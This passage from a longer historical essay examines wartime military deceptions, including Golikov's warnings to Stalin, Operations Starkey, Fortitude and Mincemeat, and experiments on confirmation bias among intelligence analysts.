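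Some Abwehr officials may also have seen the mistakes and kept quiet. Colonel T. A. Robertson, who ran MI5's double agents, came to believe, partly because of the Scruffy case, that some of his German counterparts must have realised the truth and ignored it, according to *Double cross*, a short history of the system. Masterman adds that information obtained after the war, including a report on a Major Friedrich Busch, supported the suspicion that some Abwehr officials had deliberately ignored the signs because they preferred a disloyal agent to none at all.

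An episode from early 1941 might point the same way. An agent called Snow returned from Lisbon and said he had confessed everything after his German controller accused him of working for the British. Yet the Germans had given him £10,000 and new sabotage equipment. If Snow was telling the truth, the Abwehr was financing an agent it knew was working for the British. MI5 thought it more likely that he had invented the confession because his double life had become too complicated.

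Incompetence could explain some of it too. Masterman points out that a German officer who seemed bound to notice a suspicious pattern might have been posted to Russia, or lost his files in an air raid. It was also often reasonable to keep trusting an agent. MI5 expected to lose the agents who reported preparations to invade Norway, since no invasion came. The Germans kept them, apparently thinking that the Allies had changed their plans or had fooled honest agents with dummy landing craft. After years of accurate reports, either explanation was more natural than that the agents had been lying all along.

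It made little difference to the British which explanation was right, but the Germans needed a different remedy for each problem. Better analysts might have caught the mistakes that a careless or over-trusting officer missed, but an officer who already knew the truth would have kept hiding it until somebody else examined his case.

### How Golikov graded the warnings to Stalin

Golikov, Stalin's head of military intelligence, had to worry about a more powerful reader than the Abwehr's officers did. His report of 20 March 1941 described a German plan, close to the real one, to attack with three army groups towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. But he concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after it had defeated Britain or made peace with it, and he attributed the talk of war that spring to British, or perhaps even German, disinformation. Zhukov quoted these conclusions in his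 memoirs.

Golikov also sorted his agents' reports into reliable and doubtful. By the usual account, he tended to mark warnings of an attack on the Soviet Union as doubtful and reports of an invasion of Britain as reliable. It is reasonable to grade sources and to give less weight to a report that seems implausible, but the grades become misleading when somebody then uses them as evidence. Suppose six reports out of ten warn of an attack, and an officer marks those six doubtful because they conflict with what Stalin thinks. Stalin then sees four reliable reports, all supporting his view, and may not realise that the officer used that view to grade them.

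Golikov had good reason to be afraid. Stalin's police had shot several earlier heads of Soviet military intelligence, and Stalin had dismissed Golikov's immediate predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, in 1940. Fear would explain why Golikov suppressed or altered reports that Stalin would not like, but it was still deliberate deceit.

It is harder to tell whether Golikov believed his own interpretation of the reports. Stalin's theory was not absurd, and Golikov may have believed it, as other Soviet officials did. He could have written the March report out of either fear or conviction. Stalin had made it impossible for himself to know which, so his intelligence chief's agreement should have reassured him very little.

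The Germans benefited from this without winning Golikov over. They only had to supply stories about Britain and about coming demands, which he could safely pass on.

### The listening system that Israeli leaders thought was on

Israel's error in 1973 came partly from leaving an intelligence source unused. Israeli military intelligence had a secret system for listening to Egyptian communications, known as the "special means of collection". The Egyptians might discover the system if it was used, so the Israelis kept it for an emergency. In the days before the war, some of Eli Zeira's subordinates wanted to switch it on, but he held back.

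According to Bar-Joseph, Zeira let his superiors, Elazar and the defence minister Moshe Dayan, believe that the system was working. Zeira disputed that he had misled them.

If Bar-Joseph is right about what they believed, the misunderstanding could have mattered a great deal. Suppose Elazar thought there was a 20% chance of war, and that if war was coming, the system had an 80% chance of picking up clear signs of it. If the system was on and had detected nothing, he should have lowered his estimate to about 5%. If it was off, the lack of warnings was not evidence, and he should have stayed at 20%. A commander might reasonably put off an expensive mobilisation at 5% and order one at 20%.

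This could have happened without Zeira being dishonest. He was confident that there would be no war, so he saw little reason to risk a valuable source to prove it. This made the Conception harder to correct, because he would use his best means of testing it only after he had begun to doubt it. If he knew that Elazar was counting on the system and said nothing, he was deceiving his own commander, though surely not to help Egypt.

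The Egyptians could not have planned any of this. Their exercise gave Zeira an innocent explanation for the troops at the canal, and his caution then kept the system from collecting evidence against it. Elazar could have protected himself by asking when the system had last been switched on and what it had picked up, instead of asking whether everything was in order.

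## Deceptions that failed, and some that created a new belief

Histories of deception mostly cover operations that worked, but testing Magruder's principle also requires looking at failures. If nine in ten famous successes confirmed what the enemy already thought, that might only be because deceivers nearly always choose such stories. In the CIA's count, surprise still followed 17 of the 21 deceptions that went against the enemy's expectations, but the count includes only eight failures and leaves out every deception that never led to a battle.

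### Two stories for the same enemy

Handel (1987), in *Strategic and Operational Deception in the Second World War*, describes an earlier pair of deceptions that comes close to an experiment. In the autumn of 1917 General Edmund Allenby was about to attack the Turks at Beersheba, in Palestine. He wanted them to expect the attack at Gaza, and also to keep four or five divisions far away in northern Syria in case the British landed there from Cyprus.

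The Turkish and German commanders already thought Gaza the most logical target. A British intelligence officer let a Turkish patrol capture a haversack of papers that presented the attack on Beersheba as a diversion, and the Turks believed them. The British also tried to fake preparations for a landing from Cyprus, which the Turks do not seem to have expected. They set up new camps on the island, sent false radio messages, loaded horses and equipment in full view, and began negotiating for large quantities of food. The Turks flew a special reconnaissance mission over Cyprus and apparently decided there was no threat.

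Magruder's principle predicts this result, but the two stories differed in other ways too. Allenby had a real army facing Gaza and only a small garrison on Cyprus. Handel thinks that without an existing Turkish belief to build on, Allenby had too little time and too few troops to make the landing convincing. With more of both, he might have convinced the Turks. That would also fit the principle, which is only that changing a belief is harder than reinforcing one.

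### Operation Starkey

In the spring of 1943 the Allies did not have the landing craft to invade France that year, and Churchill wanted to hide this. Lieutenant-General Frederick Morgan, who was planning the real invasion for 1944, had orders to keep the Germans expecting an invasion all summer. His deception plan, Operation Cockade, had three parts. Tindall threatened Norway, Wadham threatened Brittany, and Starkey threatened the coast near Boulogne. Coldspur's *The Demise of PROSPER* reprints the planners' description of Starkey as a feint to draw the German air force into about 14 days of intensive fighting.

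John Campbell, in a chapter of Handel's collection, shows how little the Allied commanders would commit to the deception. Morgan wanted two battleships to shell the German coastal guns, but the Admiralty would not risk them. The plan also required 6,000 heavy bomber sorties. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, called it "just the sort of thing an idle army dotes on", and the Americans preferred to keep bombing Germany. The Allies displayed about 500 landing craft, 175 of them dummies. They had used about ten times as many to invade Sicily.

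On the night of 8 September, Allied bombers attacked the Boulogne area, killing one German soldier and about 200 French civilians. The next day the fleet sailed to within 16 miles of France and turned back. German radio traffic hardly changed, and observers on the French coast seem to have noticed the ships only after they had turned back.

Starkey failed even though it threatened the stretch of coast where Rundstedt expected the main landing. Campbell argues that the Germans did not expect a cross-Channel invasion in 1943. Somebody compiling a table like the CIA's could therefore count the story as either confirming or contradicting what the Germans believed.

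Better evidence could have changed the Germans' minds about the date. In late October 1943, only weeks after ignoring Starkey, the German high command was alarmed by reports that the Allies were moving landing craft from the Mediterranean to Britain. In June 1942, German aircraft had photographed unusually many small craft along the English south coast, and Hitler had rushed reinforcements to France, although the Allies had no formal deception plan. Real shipping caused both alarms. In August 1943, however, German aircraft made few attempts to photograph the craft displayed for Starkey, and much of what the Germans heard about the operation came from agents, probably including Garbo. By 6 September, Rundstedt thought the reports so overdone that he suspected a trick to distract him from a landing in Normandy or on Germany's North Sea coast. He had also noticed that the Allied bombing was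 too light for a full invasion.

A more convincing show might still have gained very little. Rundstedt had already given up seven divisions for Italy, so few mobile troops were left in France to tie down. Hitler was also watching the Allied landing at Salerno, in Italy, on the same day. In the air, the planners hoped to repeat what they believed was a victory over Dieppe in August 1942. The RAF had in fact lost 106 aircraft there and the Germans 48, so the Germans might have come out ahead again if they had joined the battle.

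Some Germans did believe the story, but only after the deception was over. On 14 September the leading German intelligence office in the west concluded that the Allies had started a real operation and abandoned it.

Starkey's failure improved the plan for 1944. In July 1943 the planners had intended to stage a similar feint about two weeks before the Normandy landings. After Starkey they accepted that the Germans would not commit their aircraft without a real landing, so they moved the main false threat to after D-Day, and it became the second stage of Fortitude South.

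### Fortitude North

The threat to Norway in 1944 appeared to work much better. *Strategic Deception* (Donovan, 2002) describes how Colonel R. M. MacLeod, working from Edinburgh Castle, created a fictitious Fourth Army of more than 250,000 men. One corps was supposed to land near Stavanger, and another was supposed to join the Russians in attacking Narvik. Radio operators across Scotland began sending the army's messages on 22 March, and the whole network was active by 6 April. The navy gathered real ships in the Firth of Forth, where the RAF occasionally let German aircraft photograph them. The double agents Mutt and Jeff reported on the troops, and British diplomats made demands on neutral Sweden that suggested an operation nearby.

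It isn't clear how much of the radio traffic the Germans heard. Three days after the transmissions began, a German fighter strafed Edinburgh Castle, but Donovan acknowledges this may have been a coincidence. The deceivers in London relied mainly on the fact that German troops stayed in Norway.

The German divisions in Norway would probably have stayed there without the deception. Klaus-Jürgen Müller, a German historian writing in Handel's collection, traces Hitler's fear of an invasion of Norway to a real British raid on the Lofoten islands in March 1941. Hitler also valued Norway's naval bases and the route by which Germany received Swedish iron ore. He had seven divisions in Norway before the raid and eleven by June 1941. The number then stayed between about eleven and thirteen until at least March 1943, a year before MacLeod's operators sent their first message.

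Science Norway's *Hitler was likely tricked into building 300 coastal forts* credits deception with getting Hitler to build the forts and keep more than 100,000 soldiers in Norway. But a local historian interviewed in the article says Hitler was already obsessed with a British landing. Fortitude North matched that fear, so the deceivers could have seen the result they wanted even if the operation had no effect.

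The year before, General Andrew Thorne, who ran Tindall, had made the opposite mistake. Because German aircraft did so little reconnaissance, he decided that the operation had "completely failed to interest the enemy". Müller finds that the Germans were more worried about Norway in 1943 than Thorne realised, largely because of small British raids that winter. But Tindall was supposed to keep German forces where they were, and in August 1943 Hitler ordered the only armoured division in Norway to France. Most of the troops who remained were older, unfit for the Russian front, or in garrison units with little transport. Even if Fortitude North did keep some of them there in 1944, they might not have been much use in Normandy.

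### Camilla

In early 1941 General Archibald Wavell was preparing to attack the Italians in northern Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, and wanted to draw their reserves south. He told Dudley Clarke to make them think the British were about to invade British Somaliland, which Italy had captured the year before. War History Online's *Dudley Clarke* calls this plan, Operation Camilla, Clarke's first major mission.

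According to the biographical article *Dudley Clarke*, the Italians believed the story, but instead of reinforcing Somaliland they withdrew into Eritrea, where the British were attacking. Wavell then had to use some of his few troops to reoccupy Somaliland, while its former garrison strengthened the army blocking his advance at Keren.

The plan depended on an assumption about the Italians that nobody had checked. A commander facing a growing threat should reinforce his garrison if he thinks it can hold the province, but withdraw it if he thinks the province will be lost anyway. In the second case, a more convincing threat should make him withdraw sooner. To predict which he would do, the British needed to know how strong the Italians thought they were and how much they valued Somaliland.

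Clarke later explained the lesson in a letter to an American general, which Handel reprints. He wrote that a commander should tell his deceivers what he wants the enemy to do, and let them work out what the enemy must think in order to do it. He added that a deception with the right object may fail but cannot do harm. That is too optimistic, because Starkey aimed to make the enemy act and still got French civilians killed and put Garbo's network at risk.

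### Deceptions the Japanese missed or half believed

Some American deceptions never reached the enemy. In October 1943 Colonel E. O. Hunter, who ran a small deception section in India, sent a forged intelligence report to China for delivery to a Japanese agent. American officers there thought the British were better at that sort of thing and gave them the report. The British sent it back to India for their secret service to examine, and Hunter found it there a month later.

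Katherine Herbig, in her chapter on the Pacific, explains that clues could get lost even after they reached the Japanese. The Japanese army and navy had separate intelligence staffs, both short of people, and operations officers often ignored them. The Japanese sometimes missed planted evidence, especially in minor theatres, but they also missed some American mistakes, which could help the Americans.

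The first large American deception in the Pacific was Operation Wedlock, in 1944. It threatened the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, with an invasion on 15 June, the day the Americans would really land on Saipan, far to the south. The Japanese had lost their last reconnaissance base in the region, so the Americans relied mainly on false radio traffic for five American divisions and some Canadian troops. Their own naval communications office later found the traffic clumsy. Too much of it came from high-level headquarters, and one station often transmitted at quiet hours, when it was conspicuous. Herbig gives these figures:

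| | January 1944 | June 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| American troops in Alaska | 100,000 | 64,000 |
| Japanese estimate of them | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Japanese troops in the Kuriles | 25,000 | 70,000 |
| Japanese aircraft in the Kuriles | 38 | 589 |

The Japanese clearly believed in the notional troops, but it is harder to say how many real troops they sent in response. They had decided to strengthen the Kuriles in May 1943, after the Americans invaded the nearby island of Attu. A new division and 134 aircraft arrived in March 1944, before the false traffic started. Herbig concludes that Wedlock added pressure on the Japanese to do what they already intended, and that it helped the Americans at Saipan by holding men and aircraft in the north.

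The Americans also tried to convince the Japanese that the north was the main threat and that an attack would come there in mid-June, but failed. The Japanese thought the north suitable only for a secondary attack because its weather was terrible and the Kuriles had no large islands for bases. In May the garrison on one of the islands reported that an attack would probably come after the main operations further south. At the end of that month, a real American landing on Biak, near New Guinea, drew hundreds of Japanese aircraft away from the Marianas, the island group that includes Saipan, which Wedlock had failed to do.

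### Creating a belief with real carriers

The Americans had successfully planted a new belief before the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Codebreakers had warned Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, that the Japanese would attack Midway. He needed to recall two aircraft carriers from the South Pacific without the Japanese finding out. By Herbig's account, he apparently ordered the carriers to let Japanese patrol aircraft see them near the Solomon Islands on 15 May. The carriers soon left for Hawaii, and from 25 May a cruiser and a seaplane tender imitated their radio traffic.

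Naval intelligence in Tokyo told the Japanese fleet that the American carriers were still in the south, and kept to this even after the Japanese picked up a suspicious increase in radio traffic from Hawaii on 30 May. On 4 June the American carriers surprised the Japanese, who lost four carriers. Nimitz had made the Japanese believe something true, so the deceptive radio traffic only had to maintain that belief after it became false. The codebreakers were probably more important to the victory, since without them Nimitz would not have known where to send his carriers.

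### The false map at Alam el Halfa

In August 1942 the British in Egypt expected Rommel to attack towards the ridge of Alam el Halfa. His army was using captured British "going" maps, which showed how easily vehicles could cross each part of the desert, but no such map existed for the ground behind the new British positions. Francis de Guingand, General Montgomery's chief of staff, had a false one printed. It lined up with the maps the Germans already had, but showed an area of very soft sand south of the ridge as good going. The British left a tea-stained copy in a scout car that they deliberately blew up on a mine, and by the next morning the map was gone.

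This deception seems to have given the enemy a belief he lacked without requiring him to give one up. A German officer who had no idea whether the sand was firm would start at about even odds. If he thought the map was nine times as likely to show firm ground when the ground was firm as when it wasn't, seeing it would raise his confidence to 90%. He had reason to trust the map because it matched ones his army had been using, and he could not easily check the ground behind British lines. He also needed to know whether the ground was firm before he could move.

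It is uncertain whether the map changed Rommel's route. His tanks did turn towards the ridge and get stuck in the sand. De Guingand wrote that prisoners confirmed the map had sent them there, and Churchill cited the captured German general von Thoma as saying it had worked. But the historian Basil Liddell Hart pointed out that Thoma was in Russia during the battle. Rommel had planned to pass well to the south, and Liddell Hart thought he turned north only because the British minefields had delayed him.

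F. H. Hinsley, the historian of British intelligence, added that the original route crossed ground the false map marked as bad, which suggests Rommel had not relied on the map. David Hunt, a former intelligence officer, replied that the British planted the map after Rommel planned that route but before he settled on the final one. Handel leaves the question open, though he notes that nobody has suggested the Germans thought the map was fake. A fuel shortage explains the change of route at least as well as the map does.

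### Which failures came from opposing a belief

Wedlock is the clearest case, because the Americans used much the same false traffic to confirm one Japanese belief and oppose another. They made the Japanese fear a large force in the north, but could not persuade them that it would attack first. The planners of Starkey had similar difficulty changing the enemy's mind about the date, as did those of the Cyprus deception about whether a landing was likely at all. The evidence was also weak in all three cases, so stronger evidence might have worked.

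The remaining cases have other explanations. Hunter's forged report never reached the enemy, and Camilla failed because Wavell misjudged what the Italians would do once they believed it. Fortitude North may have been unnecessary, because Hitler was already doing what the deceivers wanted.

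## Historians' disputes over what Fortitude and Mincemeat changed

Hitler had filled Norway with troops three years before Fortitude North threatened it, so sceptics can easily argue that the operation changed little. Historians have raised similar objections to Fortitude South and Mincemeat, the two most famous deceptions of the war, but there is more evidence about those two, and how much they changed is less obvious.

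The effect of a deception that follows Magruder's principle is hard to see. Suppose the Germans had an 80% chance of keeping their reserves near Calais without a deception and a 95% chance with one. They kept the reserves there. If the deception could only have made them more likely to wait, the chance that it made the difference is the extra 15 points divided by 95, or about 16%. If their chance of waiting had been 10% without the deception and 60% with it, the chance that it made the difference would be about 83%. The archives might look much the same in both cases. Most of the dispute is about what the Germans would have done without the deception, and that probably changed from week to week.

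### The arguments about Fortitude

Hesketh opened his history of Fortitude with a passage from Eisenhower's report on the campaign. Eisenhower thought the Germans lost in Normandy mainly because they lacked infantry, and lacked infantry mainly because the threat to the Pas-de-Calais held the Fifteenth Army in place. Howard, quoted in Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies*, called Fortitude "perhaps the most complex and successful deception operation" in the history of war. Tavares goes further and writes that Garbo and people like him "ensured the defeat of the Third Reich".

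In *The Deceivers*, his history of Allied deception, Thaddeus Holt points out that Garbo stayed on the air for very long periods in a country full of people looking for spies, and the Abwehr saw nothing odd in it. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes Holt alongside David Kenyon, a historian of Bletchley Park, who doubts that this proves much, because even if the Abwehr believed an agent, the high command may not have believed him or acted on his reports.

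Mary Kathryn Barbier's *D-Day Deception* (2007) is a book-length sceptical account of Fortitude's effect. According to HistoryNet's summary, she argues that Allied bombing had damaged French transport so badly that the Fifteenth Army probably could not have reached Normandy in time, and that the Germans had expected a landing in the Pas-de-Calais from the start. Maxmin (2016), in *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude*, disagrees with her but reports a further argument, that German generals' quarrels over where to put their reserves left Normandy unprepared. Craig Bickell takes a middle position. According to *Operation FORTITUDE (D-Day Deception)*, Tidewater's summary of his article, he thinks the deception had mixed results before D-Day and did somewhat better afterwards.

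### Before D-Day

The sceptics are right about most of the period before 6 June. The Germans expected a landing in the Pas-de-Calais without needing Fortitude to persuade them, and Fortitude did not stop them from reinforcing Normandy. Divisions reached Caen and the Cotentin in May, and Bickell also mentions Panzer Lehr, a powerful armoured division that went to Le Mans.

The Germans also made enough mistakes to explain much of their failure on the beaches. Podliska and colleagues mainly blame Krancke and Field Marshal Hugo Sperrle, the naval and air commanders in the west, for failing to carry out existing plans. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, planned to send the fighters defending Germany to France when he gave a code word, but he took the first warnings for a feint and did not give it until 7 June.

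Maxmin credits the deception with the light American losses at Utah Beach, fewer than 600 men. But Utah is on the Cotentin, which Hitler had just reinforced, and the troops landed by mistake about 2,000 yards from their planned landing site, so luck may have helped. Maxmin also argues that a prepared defence could have pushed the Allies back into the sea. That may be true, but the argument compares the real D-Day with one on which the Germans knew the secret. Without Fortitude they still wouldn't have known it, and most of their commanders would still have been watching the coast further north.

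The deception may have gained the Allies a few hours on D-Day itself. The Historical Section records that Rundstedt's chief of staff asked for the armoured divisions in Hitler's reserve at 4.45 a.m., and that the army group was still waiting for permission at 2.30 p.m. But General von Buttlar, of the high command's operations staff, recalled that by noon nothing indicated a major strategic operation. With so little information, the staff might have hesitated even without the deception.

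### The halt of the 1st SS Panzer Division

The best single test of Fortitude came later that week. On 8 June the high command released the rest of its armoured reserve, and the 1st SS Panzer Division began to leave Belgium for Normandy. Rundstedt stopped it on the morning of 10 June. Hesketh argued that Garbo's long message caused the halt, and T. L. Cubbage sets out his evidence in Handel's collection. The Fifteenth Army's war diary, which the Historical Section used, provides a check on the hours:

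| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 June, 22.30 | Rundstedt's headquarters puts the division under Rommel's army group |
| 9 June, 00.07 to 02.09 | Garbo transmits his message to Madrid |
| 06.40 | The army group warns the Fifteenth Army that it may lose this division and two others |
| 08.55 | The Fifteenth Army begins to go on alert |
| 12.55 | The army group tells it that the high command expects a landing in Belgium the next morning |
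| 13.35 | A report of coded Allied messages to Brussels reaches the high command |
| 19.10 | A report from "Josephine", an agent in Stockholm, arrives |
| About 22.20 | A summary of Garbo's message arrives |
| 10 June, 07.30 | Rundstedt halts the division, citing "certain information" |

The German copy of Garbo's message survives. Colonel Friedrich-Adolf Krummacher, the intelligence liaison officer at the high command, underlined the words about a diversion to draw off reserves. Jodl underlined "in South-East and Eastern England" and marked the message for Hitler, and a pencilled abbreviation shows that Hitler saw it. These markings partly answer Kenyon's doubt, because they show that Garbo's report reached the men who controlled the reserves.

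But Krummacher also wrote at the bottom that the message "confirms the view already held by us" that another attack would come, and added "(Belgium?)". Garbo had named the Pas-de-Calais, so Krummacher must have had Belgium in mind for some other reason, perhaps whatever had put the Fifteenth Army on alert that morning.

The Brussels messages are a likelier cause of that alert, although Hesketh ruled them out. The Germans had gained control of an Allied organisation in Brussels, and a wireless message to it from London contained two code phrases that they took to mean an invasion fleet had sailed and would land within two days. That fits an alarm about Belgium much better than Garbo's message does. Hesketh objected that Krummacher had not thought the report worth showing to Jodl. The report also reached the high command forty minutes after the army group had passed on its warning, but the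 Germans controlling the organisation must have had it earlier and could have told the commands in the west directly. The Abwehr office that forwarded the report suspected that the Allies knew about the German control and had sent the phrases as a trick. If the office was right, the halt may still have been a success for Allied deception, though not for Garbo.

Hitler had also read a report from a source called Josephine three hours before Garbo's summary arrived, and it too predicted a second attack on the Pas-de-Calais. A German journalist in Stockholm named Kramer had invented Josephine. Hesketh found that Kramer had access to Abwehr documents and was taking the Fortitude story from them, but Hitler would have thought the two reports were independent.

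Bickell credits Brutus, who reported on the night of 8 June that Patton had said it was time to begin operations around Calais. Brutus's report is not among the three that Cubbage traces through Krummacher's office, although it might have reached Hitler's staff via Foreign Armies West.

In April 1946 Hesketh's brother Cuthbert questioned Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the former chief of the high command, at Nuremberg. Keitel did not remember the incident and first suggested that an air force or navy report of shipping might have caused it. After reading Garbo's message, he said it was "99% certain" to have been the cause. His questioner had just handed him the message, so the figure is weak evidence. Before he saw it, he had said that the high command was very nervous about moving anything from the Pas-de-Calais, which is better evidence.

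Given the timing, Garbo's report could still have had an effect. Despite the Belgian alarm, Rundstedt let the division keep moving until the morning of 10 June, by which time both Josephine's report and Garbo's had arrived. The two reports may have settled a decision that was already likely.

The halt delayed the division by about a week. On 12 June Hitler decided to send it to Normandy after all, and the Fifteenth Army issued the order on 15 June, as a replacement division was arriving from Denmark. (Bickell's date of 17 June is two days later than the army's own record.) By 25 June about half of the division had reached the area west of Paris.

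### The Fifteenth Army after D-Day

The division's delay is only a small part of Eisenhower's claim, which was about the whole Fifteenth Army. Apart from the release date of the 116th Panzer Division, which comes from Bickell, the dates here are from German war diaries:

| Division | Order or start of move | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 346th Infantry | 6 June, in parts | First two battalions across the Seine early on 7 June |
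| 2nd Panzer | Warning of a move on 9 June | Fighting in Normandy by 14 June |
| 84th Infantry | Army headquarters considers sending it on 12 June | Rommel refuses |
| 1st SS Panzer | 8 June, then again on 15 June | Half of it west of Paris by 25 June |
| 116th Panzer | Released on 18 July | South-east of Caen by 23 July |
| 326th Infantry | On its way by 20 July | Most of it in the front line by 24 July |
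| 363rd Infantry | On its way by 20 July | First troops at Rouen on 21 July |
| Remaining infantry | From 27 July | |

For about a month after the 1st SS Panzer Division left, no other complete division seems to have gone from the Fifteenth Army to Normandy. During that time the Germans brought in two SS armoured divisions from the Eastern Front and three infantry divisions, one from Bayonne, near the Spanish border, one from the Mediterranean coast, and one from around Amsterdam.

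This is a serious problem for Barbier's argument about transport. Allied aircraft slowed the Germans badly, and in late June some of the infantry had to march 150 to 200 kilometres to the front. But air attacks should have delayed troops from Bayonne more than troops just across the Seine. In July the 116th Panzer Division needed only about five days, helped by cloudy weather. Bombing can explain a delay of days, or even two weeks, but the Fifteenth Army's infantry stayed for seven weeks.

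The quality of the troops partly explains this. A British despatch in The Gazette describes German infantry in the west as ranging from poor coastal defence troops to full field divisions, and the poorest could not have moved far. But on 8 June Rundstedt told Rommel to pick out two infantry divisions in the Pas-de-Calais for Normandy, so he thought at least some were fit to go. According to the high command's war diarist, Percy Schramm, Hitler had decided by 14 June to strengthen Normandy by weakening every front except the Fifteenth Army's. Under the resulting directive, that army was to give up one division but receive two others, from Denmark and Norway.

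The Germans' earlier expectations could explain the first week or two of waiting. They explain less of the later waiting, because each Allied division that appeared in Normandy should have left fewer in England for a second landing. But on 22 June Foreign Armies West credited the American army group in England with 28 large formations, about as many as it thought Montgomery commanded. The chance that the Germans would have waited without deception was probably high on 10 June and much lower a month later. If so, the deceivers deserve more credit for keeping the Germans waiting in July than for stopping one division in June.

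### Mincemeat and the Balkans

Howard considered Mincemeat perhaps the most successful single deception of the war, though he thought Hitler's obsession with the Balkans had more effect on the Sicilian campaign. Ben Macintyre and Denis Smyth, who each wrote a book about the operation, also count it a success. Macintyre concedes that nobody can calculate its exact effect. Smyth connects Hitler's continuing worry about the Balkans with his decision in July 1943 to break off the offensive at Kursk, in Russia.

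Müller objects to how other writers have measured Mincemeat's success, usually by comparing the number of German divisions in Greece with the two in Sicily. He thinks both numbers depended mostly on German plans for an Italian collapse. Italy had good railways, so Hitler could keep most of the eleven divisions intended for occupying it outside the country until he needed them. Greece had only one poor line into it, so he had to send troops there in advance. The Germans also had 300 fighters in Sicily and 70 in Sardinia, which suggests that they took the danger to Sicily seriously.

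Müller also shows how easily a coincidence can be mistaken for a success. Hitler had first wanted to send Rommel to Italy, but Göring and the German ambassador in Rome objected that Rommel despised the Italians. In July Hitler sent him to Greece instead, and the writer David Mure credited the deception.

The dates of the orders support Müller's argument only weakly. On 12 May, the day after von Roenne assessed the letters, the high command ordered stronger defences in Greece and on the Italian islands, and Müller admits that the letters might have prompted this. But at least one of the orders refers to a directive from Hitler dated 13 April, seventeen days before the submarine released the body.

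Some of Müller's evidence is weaker. He notes that Hitler never mentioned the letters at his conferences from 19 to 21 May, but Hitler had told Dönitz on 14 May that the captured order confirmed what he thought. Müller also quotes Hitler asking an aide whether the British had planted the corpse, but his source is David Irving, whom an English judge later found to have distorted historical evidence. And Müller better explains why Germany sent troops to Greece than why it sent the 1st Panzer Division to the Peloponnese in particular, where the letters had placed the landings.

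### Belief, decision and outcome

On the first two links, each side's best evidence is as follows:

| | For the deceivers | For the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Fortitude: belief | The Germans counted and located an army group that did not exist | They expected the Pas-de-Calais, and diversions first, before the plan began |
| Fortitude: decision | Hitler took divisions from distant fronts before the Fifteenth Army's infantry | The alert of 9 June began before Garbo's message reached the high command |
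| Mincemeat: belief | Hitler used the letters to reject a correct warning about Sicily | He had named the Peloponnese as a danger point in December 1942 |
| Mincemeat: decision | An armoured division went to the area the letters named | Germany needed troops in Greece in case Italy collapsed |

The outcomes are harder to judge. Before D-Day, Allied planners feared a major counter-attack by about six armoured divisions on the fourth or fifth day, according to The Gazette. At the pace it later managed, the 1st SS Panzer Division would have arrived too late to join such an attack even if nobody had stopped it.

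The missing infantry probably mattered more. On 12 June the German corps east of the Orne reported that one of its battle groups was down to 420 men and that it needed fresh infantry. The Fifteenth Army replied that it could spare none, and the next day the corps lost three villages. On 20 June Hitler ordered an attack by six armoured divisions, but two of them had to wait for infantry to relieve them in the line. The infantry came slowly, and a British offensive forced the Germans to use up their armour in defence. Two infantry divisions from the Pas-de-Calais might have released those tanks in time for the attack, though the German field commanders expected Allied naval guns to stop it anyway. Eisenhower wrote only that the Fifteenth Army "might possibly have defeated us". Even if Barbier is right that the Allies would have won without Fortitude, the deception could still have saved them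 weeks of fighting and many lives.

Mincemeat's effect on the fighting in Sicily was probably smaller. The 1st Panzer Division had only 83 tanks when it went to Greece, and Hitler might not have sent it to Sicily anyway. At his conferences on 19 and 20 May he was reluctant to reinforce the island, and for a time he considered withdrawing the German divisions already there because he feared an Italian collapse would trap them.

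## Methods for detecting deception, and how people perform in experiments

Psychologists can give the same reports to people who hold different beliefs and compare how they interpret them, though no experiment can show how long the Fifteenth Army would have waited in June 1944 without Garbo. These experiments measure the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, which Magruder's principle relies on, and test some of the methods that intelligence services use to counter it.

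### How people treat evidence against their beliefs

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment that Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner ran in 1989 with U.S. Army tactical intelligence analysts. Working in pairs, the analysts read about a battlefield, judged which of three routes the enemy would attack along, and said how confident they were. They then received 45 reports in three batches of 15. Each batch contained three reports supporting each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral reports.

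A simple count of the reports gave the analysts no reason to become more confident, but their confidence tended to rise whichever route they had picked at the start. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but they gave it less weight than a supporting one and sometimes decided that the enemy had planted it.

Cheikes, Lehner and their colleagues then tried a harder problem on 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The problem was to explain the explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa* in April 1989, whose cause remains uncertain. The participants considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or a sailor had planted a device. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the explanations after each batch. They also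 scored each piece from −2 to +2 for how well it supported each explanation. The experimenters had ordered the evidence so that ramming and sabotage looked more likely at first and friction looked more likely by the end.

The more points people gave an explanation, the more generously they scored the next batch of evidence for it. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Mostly they gave unwelcome evidence too little weight rather than reversing its meaning. In 984 ratings of evidence that the experimenters thought clearly counted for or against an explanation, participants scored it the opposite way only 14 times.

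Some analysts do better. In another test, about two-thirds of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets weighed the evidence on both sides, and only a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. Their task was easier, though, because the experimenters had already marked each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation.

Political scientists used to worry that contrary facts might make people hold a mistaken belief more firmly. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that had this effect. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their side. In a series of survey experiments, Alexander Coppock found that supporters and opponents of a policy who read the same evidence changed their views in the same direction and by similar amounts.

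This counts heavily against the strong form of Magruder's principle, that changing an enemy's mind is nearly hopeless. It doesn't rule out the modest form, because a general who goes from 5% sure to 15% sure has shifted towards the evidence but still won't move his army. The political experiments also didn't involve an enemy. Someone who reads a correction in a survey has little reason to think that its author wants to destroy him, but an intelligence officer has to consider that possibility.

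### Why being suspicious may not help

Heuer thinks the obvious advice to a possible target, to be more alert to deception, often does no good and can make things worse.

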